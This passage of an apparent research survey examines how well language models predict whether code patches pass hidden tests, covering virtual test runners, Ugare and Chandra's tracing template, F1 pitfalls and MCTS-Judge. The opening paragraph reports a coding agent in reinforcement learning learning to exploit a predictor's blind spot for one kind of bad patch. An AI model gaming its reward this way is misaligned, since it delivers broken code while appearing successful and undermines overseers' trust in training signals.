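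A predictor's average accuracy on ordinary patches doesn't show how well it will resist this kind of exploitation. If it reliably accepts one type of bad patch, the agent is rewarded for those patches and learns to produce more of them, so the predictor's mistakes become much more common than they were in the test set. The reasoning version also accepted about 27% of failing patches in the earlier comparison, but the agent apparently found no easy way to exploit those errors during this run, though it might have with longer training.

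The virtual test runner can also choose among several attempts at the same task. Sun and colleagues had their agent make eight attempts and ran the 32B version three times to judge each one. Choosing the attempt with the highest average verdict raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two older verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6% with the same number of attempts.

But those verifiers scored the record of the agent's attempt, while the virtual test runner also had the hidden tests and the reference patch. A developer fixing a new bug has no reference patch, so the 68.2% shows the predictor's usefulness only for cases where someone already has a solution and a set of tests but can't run them, as can happen when preparing training data from old repositories.

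### Errors that missing tests can't explain

The predictors had the tests' code in both experiments, so missing test content can explain almost none of their errors. A few details could still be absent, such as part of a very long test file. Flaky tests probably add few errors too, because Ding and colleagues' reruns of SWE-bench Verified evaluations rarely gave different results.

For Bogomolov and Zharov's examples, most of the remaining errors are probably simulation errors. The failing tests started to pass when the developers changed the project's code, so the cause of each failure was normally in code that the model could read. The prompt didn't include the source of outside libraries or a full description of the environment, so a correct prediction might depend on what the model learned in training about, for example, how a particular version of the numerical library NumPy handles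 an unusual array. Some of GPT-5.5's 53 missed failures may depend on such details, but a missing library or an unsuitable machine can't fully explain those failures, because the same tests passed after the fix.

The virtual test runner was missing much more of the relevant code. Its listed inputs include the two patches and the tests, but not the rest of the repository. This may not matter if the submitted patch does the same thing as the reference patch, which is known to pass. Otherwise, the result can depend on functions that neither patch shows. For example, a patch might make a function return a tuple instead of a list. A pass-to-pass test could then fail because another function, in a file outside the predictor's inputs, tries to append to the result.

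The virtual test runner's 23% error rate therefore combines simulation errors with errors caused by missing program code, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. Giving the same predictor the code that each test executes would help separate the two.

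## Tracing visible tests to compare two patches

Sun and colleagues' virtual test runner read the submitted patch and the reference patch, but not the repository around them. Ugare and Chandra, two researchers at Meta, gave language-model agents both patches and the repository, and asked them to compare a new patch with the developers' fix by tracing the tests through the code. The agents could read the task description and the tests, and search and open files over many steps, but they couldn't run the project's code or its tests. Ugare and Chandra took the correct answers from real test runs.

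### Equivalence modulo tests

Two patches are equivalent modulo tests if every required test gives the same result with either of them. Let T be the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and let r(t, P) be the result of test t when patch P is in place. Then:

```
P and Q are equivalent modulo tests
    if and only if  r(t, P) = r(t, Q)  for every t in T
```

The reference patch passes every test in T. A new patch is therefore equivalent to it exactly when the new patch also passes every test, so an agent that judges whether the two are equivalent is also predicting the new patch's verdict. This doesn't hold for every pair of patches. If one fails only test A and the other fails only test B, both have the verdict "fail", but they aren't equivalent.

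Equivalence modulo tests is much weaker than behaving identically on every input. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. For each patch, an auditor tried to write a new test that would fail with that patch and pass with the reference patch, and succeeded for 26.8% of the patches. Some of these tests may check details that the task description leaves open, so some of the patches that fail them may still be correct.

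A judge who rejected a patch for any difference in behaviour from the reference would therefore be too strict. Suppose 100 patches pass and 100 fail, and 27 of the passing ones differ from the reference in ways the tests don't check. If the judge found every difference, they would reject those 27 along with the 100 failing patches and be about 87% accurate. To do better, the judge has to work out which differences the tests can detect.

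### A form that asks for traces

Ugare and Chandra call their method semi-formal reasoning. The agent fills in a fixed template that resembles a proof, but it writes in ordinary language and no program checks the steps. The template asks for:

1. the definition of equivalence modulo tests, with a reminder that only the required tests count;
2. premises stating what each patch changes and what the tests check;
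3. for each fail-to-pass test, a claim that it will pass or fail with the first patch and a similar claim for the second, each supported by a trace through the code;
4. the same claims for any pass-to-pass tests that the patches could affect differently;
5. the edge cases that the tests actually exercise;
6. either a counterexample, meaning a named test with different results for the two patches, or a reason why none exists;
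7. a conclusion that lists the test results and answers yes or no.

The separate claims are meant to stop an agent from ending its analysis once it notices that two patches look alike. But the template is only an instruction, and an agent can write "pass" without tracing anything.

The template also requires an agent that answers "not equivalent" to name a test and explain its result under each patch, while an agent that answers "equivalent" needs to give only a general reason why no such test exists. The agent also decides which pass-to-pass tests the patches could affect. If it gets that wrong, it may never examine the test that fails.

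### A Django function that hides a built-in one

One pair of patches concerned the code `y` in Django's date formatting, which prints the last two digits of a year and went wrong for years before 1000. For the year 476 it should print `76`. The second patch divided the year by 100 and printed the remainder as two digits, which works. The first patch is in this condensed version of the file:

```python
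class DateFormat:
    def y(self):
        return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

# much further down the same file
def format(value, format_string):
    return DateFormat(value).format(format_string)
```

Python's built-in `format(476, "04d")` pads the number to `0476`, whose last two characters are `76`. An agent without the template reasoned this way and concluded that the two patches were equivalent.

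However, Python looks for a name inside the current function first, then in the rest of the file, and then among built-in functions. The file defines its own `format`, so the patch calls that function. It takes a date, but the patch passes it the number 476. In Django's date codes, `d` stands for the day of the month, so the function tries to read the day from 476. A number has no day, so the program stops with an error.

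The agent that used the template looked up the definition of `format`, followed the call and named a test that would fail with the first patch. The test's year hardly matters, because the patch passes a plain number for every date, which breaks `y` for 2026 as well as 476.

The first agent made a simulation error, since the repository contained the definition and the agent didn't look for it. A predictor that saw only the two patches could have given the same wrong answer because it was missing program code.

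### Hard pairs and randomly chosen patches

The first experiment used 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult. Accuracy rose from 78.2% (133 correct) without the template to 88.8% (151 correct) with it. The agents also took about 2.8 times as many steps with the template.

For the second experiment, Ugare and Chandra randomly sampled 100 patches that passed the tests and 100 that failed, all written by a coding agent running Gemini 3 Pro for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They compared each patch with the reference patch.

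| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call with the task description and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% | 1 |
| One call that also includes the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% | 1 |
| Agent exploring freely | 84.5% | 87.0% | about 20 |
| Agent using the template | 91.5% | 93.0% | 43 and 38 |

They also tried a method without a language model. Python's difflib library measures how similar two texts are by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the combined length. Accepting every patch that scored above 0.4 was 73% accurate. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because 0.4 was the cut-off that worked best on these same 200 patches.

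Similarity scores, which some projects have used as a training reward, are insensitive to small bugs. The lines `if count < limit:` and `if count <= limit:` have a similarity of 0.97, but they behave differently when `count` equals `limit`. Zeng and colleagues describe a patch for the plotting library matplotlib that passed its tests despite a similarity of only 0.468.

Opus 4.5 got one fewer patch right when it explored the repository freely for about 20 steps than when it was given the changed files in a single call. Sonnet 4.5 gained five patches from exploring. The template then added 12 correct answers for Opus and 14 for Sonnet, which suggests that the models had more trouble deciding what to check in the code than getting access to it. But the template also roughly doubled the number of steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps. Testing an agent told to take 40 steps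 without the template would help separate the two effects.

The template was less reliable on related tasks. In one, the agent had to find the lines responsible for a failing Java test. With the template, Opus 4.5 included all the faulty lines in its top five guesses for 43 of 90 bugs, up from 39, while Sonnet 4.5 went from 28 to 27. On questions about how code behaves, Opus's score rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, while Sonnet's barely changed.

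A long trace can also make a wrong answer look better supported. One question asked whether a program needed to check for an empty directory name. Opus traced five functions, found a way for the name to be empty and concluded that the check was necessary. It had missed later code that already handled an empty name.

Ugare and Chandra describe 93% accuracy as approaching the reliability needed for rewards in reinforcement learning. How useful that accuracy is depends on the share of patches that pass, which in training is often far from half. Suppose the predictor is wrong about 7% of passing patches and 7% of failing ones, and only 10 patches in 100 pass. It would accept 9.3 good patches and 6.3 bad ones on average, so about 40% of the patches it rewarded would be bad. The published figures give only accuracy, so the actual error rates for passing and failing patches may differ.

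### Why Opus 4.5 still made mistakes

With the template, Opus 4.5 was wrong about 14 of the 200 patches. Ugare and Chandra identified three main causes but did not say how many errors each produced.

Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, although the template required tracing. When the function's code was in the repository, this was a simulation error like the one in the Django example.

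In other cases, the agent noticed a difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it couldn't affect the tests. This was also a simulation error, because the agent could read the tests and check which inputs they used.

The remaining cause was missing program code. Some patches called third-party libraries whose source wasn't available, and the agent guessed what a function did from its name. For example, the `round` function in the numerical library NumPy turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. If a patch uses it to round 2.5 and a test requires 3, the patch fails. A predictor that guessed from the name might expect the patch to pass, even though it had read the test.

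The predictor had the tests but not all the code they run, so these errors are neither purely simulation errors nor purely missing-content errors. A missing library can therefore raise the error floor even when every test is visible.

Missing library code is usually much easier to supply than missing tests. Most libraries that open-source projects use are public, so an experimenter can add the right version's source to the files the agent may read, without building an environment to run it. A model that learned the library during training may not need the source.

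### Help from the reference patch and from memory

A reference patch shows what a correct fix looks like and reduces the number of tests the agent has to trace. Since the reference patch passes every test, the agent only needs to find where the new patch behaves differently and check the tests that reach that point, because all the others must pass. Without a reference patch, the agent has to check each test separately.

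The results suggest that this help was substantial. Always giving the same answer would be right for half of the 200 patches. Text similarity was right for 73%, and a single call to Opus 4.5 was right for 86.0% without opening a file. The template was right for 93.0%, so the single call achieved 36 of the template's 43-point gain over always giving the same answer.

The reference patch may not account for all 36 points, because a model can also spot bugs by reading the new patch alone. It is also unclear whether the patches shown in the single call included the one that adds the tests. Judging the same 200 patches again without the reference would measure its contribution directly.

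Memorisation may also have helped. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned other models over as many as 15 turns to find out what they remembered of the benchmark. Opus 4.5, the model used for the 93.0% result, recalled the developers' fix for one task in the astronomy library Astropy. It gave the file, the method and the changed lines, and quoted the comment above them.

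Memory of this sort helps a model more when it is writing a patch than when it is comparing two. The comparing agent already has the reference patch and the tests, so remembering them adds little. It is also unlikely to have memorised the patches it was judging, because Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both came out in November 2025. But familiarity with a project could still help it trace code correctly. A model that had read a lot of Django's source might know about the second `format` function without looking it up.

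### The template without a reference patch

In October 2026, He and colleagues tested the template on patches from repositories newer than the models, with the tests visible and no reference patch. They compared it with a plain agent that had the same tools and 60-turn limit. They also tested their own method, in which a separate program stores the agent's findings and can reject its verdict. Half the patches in each set passed.

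| Model | Test set | Plain agent | Template | Program-checked record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench-Live | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSWE | 65.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5 | DeepSWE | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSWE | 47.5% | 48.0% | 49.3% |

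The template's advantage largely disappeared. With Opus 4.8, the template got one fewer patch right than the plain agent on SWE-bench-Live and seven more on DeepSWE. Both ran only once on each set, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Losing the reference patch likely contributed to the drop from 93.0% to about 69%, because the template was designed for comparing two patches. He and colleagues also chose harder cases, including the DeepSWE pairs described earlier, and the median DeepSWE solution is 844 lines long. Unfamiliar repositories may have lowered the scores as well. These changes all came at once, so the results don't show how much each one mattered. A weaker model is an unlikely reason for the drop, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5.

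The program-checked record adds the enforcement that the template lacks. For each test it examines, the agent must record a predicted result and cite a line of code that exists. The program blocks acceptance of a patch if any recorded result is a failure. Before accepting, the agent must also recheck its least certain conclusion and account for the tests it didn't trace. This makes "pass" the harder answer to justify, whereas the original template required more evidence for "not equivalent".

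The stricter rules helped GLM-5 and MiniMax most on SWE-bench-Live, mainly because the models rejected more bad patches. On DeepSWE, both models stayed close to 50%, the score for always giving the same answer. In a separate test of GLM-5, He and colleagues kept the original template but stored the agent's findings in a lasting record, which raised the F1 score for failing patches only from 0.268 to 0.301. Adding an early version of the new form and its rules for refusing a verdict raised it to 0.383. However, the program checks only that a cited line exists, not that it supports the agent's claim.

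The agents could read the tests in all of these experiments. Ugare and Chandra wrote in their March 2026 paper that the next section would extend the method to patches without available tests, but that section is about locating faults and uses a visible failing test. The abstract of their talk at a programming-languages workshop in June doesn't report a result without tests either.

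## The same patches judged with and without the tests

The results in the previous section don't show how much the visible tests helped. Measuring that requires judging the same patches twice, once with the tests visible and once without. Yadavally and colleagues, a team at Amazon, published an early comparison of this kind in January 2025. The patches came from an agent working on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and Claude 3 Opus judged them from different material:

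- the issue alone;
- the reference patch;
- all the new tests at once;
- one new test at a time, the method described earlier.

The last method had an F1 score of 82.1% for whole patches. Yadavally and colleagues report that it beat the other methods by 38.9% to 72.5%. These are relative gains, so the other F1 scores ranged from about 48% (82.1 ÷ 1.725) to about 59% (82.1 ÷ 1.389). Showing the tests appears to have raised F1 from about 48% to 82%.

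However, the model did no better with all the tests in one prompt than with none. The large gain appeared only when it judged one test at a time, so splitting up the judging must have mattered as well as the tests' content. Yadavally and colleagues partly agree, concluding that tests are a better reference than the developers' code, especially because tests let a model assess a patch piece by piece.

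The lack of improvement shows only that a 2024 model made poor use of a prompt containing many tests. The size of the gain from judging one test at a time is also doubtful, because the F1 scores being compared were computed on data with different shares of positive labels.

### Working out the share of positive labels

F1 depends on how many cases belong to the class that counts as positive. A reader can recover that share from a predictor's accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose a share s of the labels is positive. The predictor misses s × (1 − recall) of all cases and raises false alarms on s × recall × (1/precision − 1). Together these are all its errors, which gives:

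```
s = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)
```

The ten programs used earlier to define these measures provide a check on the formula. With "pass" as the positive class, accuracy was 0.70, precision 5/6 and recall 5/7. The formula gives s = 0.70, which matches the seven of ten programs that passed.

The formula gives about 31% positive labels for the baseline methods in Yadavally and colleagues' results and about 69% for the one-test-at-a-time method. The agent that wrote the patches resolved 31% of its tasks, which matches only the baseline figure.

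The mismatch can also be derived from accuracy and F1 alone. The one-test-at-a-time method had an accuracy of 71.4%, or 286 errors per 1,000 patches. F1 is twice the number of correct positive predictions, divided by the sum of that doubled count and the number of errors. An F1 of 82.1% therefore implies about 656 correct positive predictions per 1,000 patches. This means at least 65.6% of the labels were positive, more than twice the share of tasks that the agent resolved.

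A predictor that always answers "positive" has a precision of s and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2s ÷ (1 + s). This is a useful yardstick for the published scores:

| Method | Positive labels | F1 | F1 from always answering "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring baseline | 31% | about 48% | 47.3% |
| Highest-scoring baseline | 31% | about 59% | 47.3% |
| One test at a time | 69% | 82.1% | 81.7% |

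A predictor that read nothing would have gone from 47.3% to 81.7% just because the share of positive labels changed, which accounts for almost all of the apparent improvement. The best baseline beat this predictor by about 12 points, while the one-test-at-a-time method beat it by less than half a point.

If 690 of every 1,000 labels were positive, the one-test-at-a-time method would have found 656 of them. It would have correctly identified only 58 of the 310 negative cases and wrongly labeled the other 252 positive. That gives a precision of about 72% and a recall of about 95%.

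Accuracy is easier to compare here, because always guessing the more common label is right 69% of the time, whether 31% or 69% of the labels are positive. The method's accuracy of 71.4% is 2.4 points higher. If the experiment included one patch for each of the 300 tasks, that gap is about seven patches, which could easily be due to chance.

The row for random guessing is also inconsistent, because it lists an F1 of 31.7% while its precision and recall imply about 73.9%. The published figures don't explain why the labels differ between rows, and without an explanation, the F1 scores can't show how much the tests helped.

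Some of the paper's best-known numbers are also mislabelled. The abstract gives 84.8% as the share of whole patches predicted correctly, but that is the single-test accuracy given earlier, and always answering "pass" would have matched it. The conclusion gives 82.1% for whole patches, but that is the F1 score. It also gives an accuracy of 91.5% for single tests. If that is an F1 score too, always answering "pass" would have scored higher, at 91.9%.

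### Newer comparisons

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to change only whether a judge of patches can see the tests. Ugare and Chandra's comes closest. In it, Claude Opus 4.5 was only one point more accurate as an agent exploring freely than in a single call with the issue and patches. Both versions had the reference patch, but the agent gained access to both the tests and the repository.

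*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examines patches that 35 coding-agent configurations wrote for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. Three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, judged each patch, seeing only the patch and the issue. Li then gave 489 of these patches to GPT-5.5, along with the reference patch, the changes to the tests and the list of tests that had to pass. GPT-5.5 did not see the test results or the other models' answers.

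| What the three judges had said without the tests | Patches | GPT-5.5 agreed with the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Most accepted a patch that failed | 175 | 134 (77%) |
| Most rejected a patch that passed | 175 | 89 (51%) |
| All agreed with the test result | 139 | 135 (97%) |

In each of the 350 cases in the first two rows, most of the three judges had been wrong. Given the tests and a reference patch, GPT-5.5 agreed with the test results in 223 of them, or 64%. This suggests that the added material can correct many mistakes, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the tests alone, because GPT-5.5 is a different model from the three judges and the reference patch may account for much of the improvement.

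The question also differed in that GPT-5.5 could judge a patch correct even if it would fail the tests. In 18 of the 41 cases where it defended a failing patch, it noted that the tests might require more than the issue did.

Li also chose most of these patches because the judges had got them wrong. A judge's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so asking again would correct some of those mistakes even with no new material. When Li repeated the same request for a large sample of patches, between 7.6% and 11.5% of the answers changed, depending on the model. The share is probably higher among patches that the judges disagreed about. Measuring how much the tests contributed would require GPT-5.5 to judge the same 489 patches again without the tests.

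Extra material can also mislead a judge. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model graded patches against a rubric, a checklist of what a correct fix must do. The first drafts of the rubric followed the reference patch too closely, and the judge rejected many valid patches that solved the problem another way. Its agreement with a human panel was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

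After people edited the rubrics to remove errors and unnecessary requirements, the precision of the judge's acceptances rose from 0.60 to 0.65. The correct answers here came from human reviewers instead of test runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to predicting test results. The effect still shows why an experiment on tests should include the reference patch in both conditions or in neither.

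### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean experiment would keep the model, patches, question, repository access and amount of reasoning the same with and without the tests. Sun and colleagues' predictor always saw the tests, and step-by-step reasoning made it much more accurate, so a difference in reasoning could easily be mistaken for an effect of the tests.

The way of dividing up the work needs a control of its own. Crossing it with the visibility of the tests gives four conditions:

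| | One judgement of the whole patch | Several smaller judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests shown** | All the tests in one prompt | One test per prompt |
| **Tests hidden** | The issue and the patch | One likely requirement per prompt |

Yadavally and colleagues' experiment had no condition in which a model first uses the issue to list what the tests probably check and then judges each item separately. If this did as well as judging one real test at a time, the benefit would come from splitting up the judgment. Zeng and colleagues built a similar verifier. It writes two to four questions about a patch, which can include what tests would confirm that the patch is correct, and separate agents search the repository for answers. But the verifier also reads the reference patch, so its results can't show whether splitting up the judgment is enough on its own.

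Hiding the tests takes some care. In the first run of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the researchers graded each request inside the coding agent's own working copy, which left the tests there for later requests. In the second run, they saved the agent's files before adding any tests and graded a disposable copy. If a judge can search the repository, the tests should be kept out of it too. The judge also shouldn't have access to the project's history, where it could find the developers' fix, so Ugare and Chandra disabled the version-control commands.

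Running the two conditions at different times can distort the comparison even if every setting is the same. In *BOBA*, the connection to one model was faulty during its run with visible tests, and another model's run with visible tests used differently configured servers. *BOBA* therefore doesn't attribute the change in those two models' scores to seeing the tests.

Li avoided this problem in a randomised experiment on a different kind of material, the message in which a coding agent describes its finished work. For each of 2,100 combinations of agent and issue, the judges saw the patch in three versions:

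1. the patch alone;
2. the patch with the agent's own final message;
3. the patch with a message that the same agent had written about another issue.

The third version is a placebo that lengthens the prompt with text in the same style but unrelated to the patch. Li sent the three versions one after another in random order, so a temporary fault would be unlikely to affect only one of them.

Li expected the judges to accept more failing patches when they saw the agents' messages, but found no such effect. The share they accepted changed by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The 95% intervals, based on about 820 failing patches, were roughly ±2 to 3 points.

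The same design would work for tests. The judge would see the patch alone, with its own tests, or with tests for another issue in the same project. The other issue's tests would serve as a placebo, showing whether an improvement came from what the tests require of this patch or from general information about the project's conventions. With about as many failing patches as Li used, an effect of five points would probably be detectable, although tests may change more answers than the messages did, which would make the estimate noisier.

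Comparing the two answers for each patch also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that showing the judge the tests corrects 90 of 1,000 verdicts and makes 40 others wrong, a gain of 5 points. The 95% interval for the gain is then about 2.8 to 7.2 points. If the two accuracies were 80% and 85% but came from different sets of 1,000 patches, the interval would be about 1.7 to 8.3 points. Both calculations treat patches as independent, but several patches often address the same issue, so the analysis should resample whole issues, as Li did.

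The choice of patches also affects the comparison. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) used 1,340 patches for 335 issues, and almost exactly half of the patches had passed. The researchers removed empty patches and those that changed only comments or tests, because a judge could reject them without understanding the code. In Li's data, each of the three judges rejected all 271 empty patches. Including many such patches would raise accuracy both with and without the tests and make the effect of the tests look smaller.

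The results should include the number of patches in each of the four combinations of prediction and verdict. Readers could then calculate the accuracy and the F1 score for either class, and see any change in the share of positive labels.

### Which part of a test helps

Even a clean comparison would measure missing content and easier reasoning together. Showing the judge part of each test could help to separate them.

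Suppose the description of the `median` function from the start says only "return the median", and the hidden test is `assert median([]) is None`. A judge could receive the description alone, the description and the call `median([])` without the expected result, or the full test.

A judge given only the description may overlook the case of an empty list. If it also sees the test's call, it can work out that the function crashes, because an empty list has no item to return. But it needs the full test to determine whether the expected result is a crash, a zero or `None`.

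Any improvement from the first version to the second would come from knowing which cases the tests cover and having a definite input to trace, and any further improvement in the third would come from knowing the required result. Some of that further improvement could still come from easier reasoning, since the judge could have worked out the expected result of a call such as `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` from the description.

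Before the experiment, people could mark which expected results follow from the description and which depend on an arbitrary choice. If seeing the full tests helped only with the first group, a better reasoner could achieve the same gain without seeing the expected results. A gain on the second group would be much stronger evidence of missing information, particularly in projects too new for the model to have memorised.

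## Judging short programs from the problem description alone

The request "return the median" doesn't specify what to return for an empty list. Programming contests try to avoid such gaps by specifying which inputs are allowed, what the program must print for each, and usually how much time and memory it may use. If the description determines every output, a correct program that stays within the limits passes whatever tests the organisers chose.

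The share of possible test sets that a correct program passes, η, is 1, so hiding the tests causes no unavoidable prediction errors for it. Hiding them matters only for wrong programs, because the tests may not include an input that exposes the bug.

### A bug with only one failing input

Suppose a contest problem gives a whole number n from 3 to 500 and asks whether it is prime. Someone submits this function:

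```python
def is_prime(n):
    return pow(2, n - 1, n) == 1
```

The call to `pow` raises 2 to the power n − 1 and returns the remainder after division by n. This remainder is 1 for every prime above 2 but for very few other numbers. For n = 9, the remainder of 256 divided by 9 is 4, so the function correctly returns `False`.

The only exception up to 500 is 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2¹⁰ by 341 leaves a remainder of 1. So does dividing 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴, and the function therefore classifies 341 as prime.

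The program is wrong for 341 and right for the other 497 allowed inputs. If the organisers draw 20 different inputs at random, they have about a 4% chance (20/498) of including 341. The best prediction is "pass", which is wrong 4% of the time. A judge who found the bug and therefore predicted "fail" would be wrong about the verdict 96% of the time.

Organisers who know this shortcut might include 341 in the tests on purpose. If half of them did, even a perfect reasoner would be wrong about this function half the time. If they tested all 498 inputs, the function would always fail, and a perfect reasoner would always predict that correctly.

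In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar bug in a program from USACO, an American programming contest. The program had to construct an array whose minimum over certain stretches matched given values. It used zero to mean "no minimum required here", but a required minimum could also be zero. For a one-element array with a required minimum of zero, it printed −1 even though `[0]` is a valid answer. No official test exposed the bug, so the program got full marks.

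### How MCTS-Judge adds computation

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, tested how much extra computation improves judgements of this sort. Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of choices and spends more effort on those that have scored well. It never runs the program:

1. Before the search, GPT-4o writes five test cases from the problem description. It checks each one five times and keeps those that pass every check.
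2. The judging model works through a sequence of up to nine steps. At each step, it either examines one aspect of the program, such as its logic, and answers "yes" or "no", or skips the step.
3. A majority vote over these answers, combined with an overall judgement, gives the sequence's verdict.
4. The model takes three of GPT-4o's inputs and traces the program line by line, keeping track of the variables. It does this seven times per input, and the majority decides whether the output matches GPT-4o's answer. The program passes only if all three outputs match.
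5. The sequence earns a reward if its verdict agrees with this simulated test.

The search repeats steps 2 to 5 eight times. Each repetition is called a rollout. It then picks one sequence, favouring those with higher rewards, and uses its verdict. During the search, this score mostly determines which step to try next:

```
score = Q/N + 3 × sqrt( ln(N_parent) / N )
```

Q is the total reward of the sequences that included the step, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_parent is the number of times the search has reached the point before it. The first part is larger for steps that have led to rewards, and the second is larger for steps that the search has rarely tried.

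Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 competition-level problems from the APPS collection. In their best-known result, the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model with 16 billion parameters, rose from 41% to 80%, but they also gave the model a reference solution. Without one, its accuracy rose from 49% to 71%.

| Judging model | Direct answer | MCTS-Judge | Direct answer, with reference | MCTS-Judge, with reference |
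|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61% | 74% | 62% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 49% | 71% | 41% | 80% |
| Codestral 22B | 43% | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 62% | 56% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 72% | 65% | 76% |

All of these models date from 2024. With only 100 problems, a score of 71% has a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 80%, so the differences between models are uncertain. Still, every model improved, by about 16 points on average both with and without the reference. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 78% without a reference or any search, so training a model to reason at length worked at least as well.

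No model saw the hidden tests, and GPT-4o wrote its test cases from the problem description alone, so the gains must come from better reasoning. Giving the same model more computation doesn't fully explain them, because GPT-4o was stronger than most of the judging models and contributed its own understanding of the problem.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with the reference solution. Running all the checks and taking a vote raised accuracy from 41% to 54%. Tree search raised it to 65% when the rewards came from the model's self-consistency or its evaluation of its own reasoning, and to 78% when they came from the simulated tests. Letting the model help choose the next check added the last two points. The simulated tests, which trace concrete inputs, therefore accounted for about a third of the total gain.

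### More depth, rollouts and simulated tests

Accuracy also rose when they increased the search depth or the number of rollouts, test cases or traces per case. The size of the gain depended on the model and on which setting they changed.

Adding test cases can make predictions worse if the tracing is unreliable. Suppose the model traces a correct program accurately 80% of the time and its errors are independent. With one trace for each of three inputs, the program would pass the simulated test only 51% of the time (0.8³). Taking the majority of seven traces per input gives the right result for each input about 97% of the time, and for all three about 90% of the time. Using ten inputs instead of three would catch more rare bugs, but even with seven traces per input, the correct program would pass only about 71% of the time. In practice, a model often repeats the same mistake, so seven traces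 probably help less than this.

The token counts that Wang and colleagues report probably leave out much of the computation. They give an average of 2,065 reasoning tokens per program, plus 412 for the simulations, compared with 5,631 for o1-preview. However, their settings allow up to 72 checks and 168 simulated traces per program. At those limits, the reported tokens would average about ten per check or trace, far too few to trace a program line by line.

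### When explanations increase false rejections

Asking a model to write more doesn't always improve its judgement. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 700 correct solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three collections of short problems. When asked only whether the code met the requirement, the models accepted between 52% and 78% of the solutions according to the study's summary, although one result in its table is 80%.

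When the models were also prompted to give an explanation and a fix for any code they rejected, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval fell from 52% to 11%, Claude's from 78% to 67%, and Gemini's from 59% to 53%. GPT-4o accepted 85% with a different prompt, which told it to describe what the program should do, then what it does, and then compare the two.

These are older models, and the scores measure only false rejections. A model that accepted everything would have scored 100%, so the comparison prompt may have made GPT-4o more lenient without making it more accurate.

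In a follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired each correct solution with a buggy version. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates, weighted equally because each task has one correct and one buggy program.

| Model and problems | Prompt | Buggy code accepted | Correct code rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Yes or no | 2.4% | 26.2% | 86% |
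| | With explanation | 0.0% | 58.5% | 71% |
| | With explanation and fix | 0.0% | 73.2% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | Yes or no | 2.4% | 26.2% | 86% |
| | With explanation | 1.2% | 34.1% | 82% |
| | With explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | Yes or no | 6.6% | 58.5% | 67% |
| | With explanation | 6.9% | 55.7% | 69% |
| | With explanation and fix | 5.4% | 62.3% | 66% |

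For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the longest prompt prevented four false acceptances and caused 77 extra false rejections. With the plain question, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26% in the second, so small changes in the set-up seem to matter a lot.

The order of the steps may explain why the extra writing didn't help. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the model couldn't use its explanation to reach the verdict, but the request for a fix may still have led it to expect a bug. The comparison prompt and MCTS-Judge both put the analysis before the verdict.

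Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the model said the algorithm was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it added a requirement that the description didn't contain. Some of those added requirements may reflect real gaps in the descriptions, since these collections don't always specify behaviour as fully as a contest does.

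### From CodeJudge-Eval to the 2026 contests

Reasoning models have become much better at this task since 2024. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 1,860 programs written for 457 APPS problems. In the easiest version of the test, a model chose between "correct", "doesn't compile" and "has other errors". GPT-4o's accuracy was 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 80%, close to the 81% a model would get by always choosing "has other errors". Claude had the highest F1 score averaged over the three answers, at only 51 out of 100.

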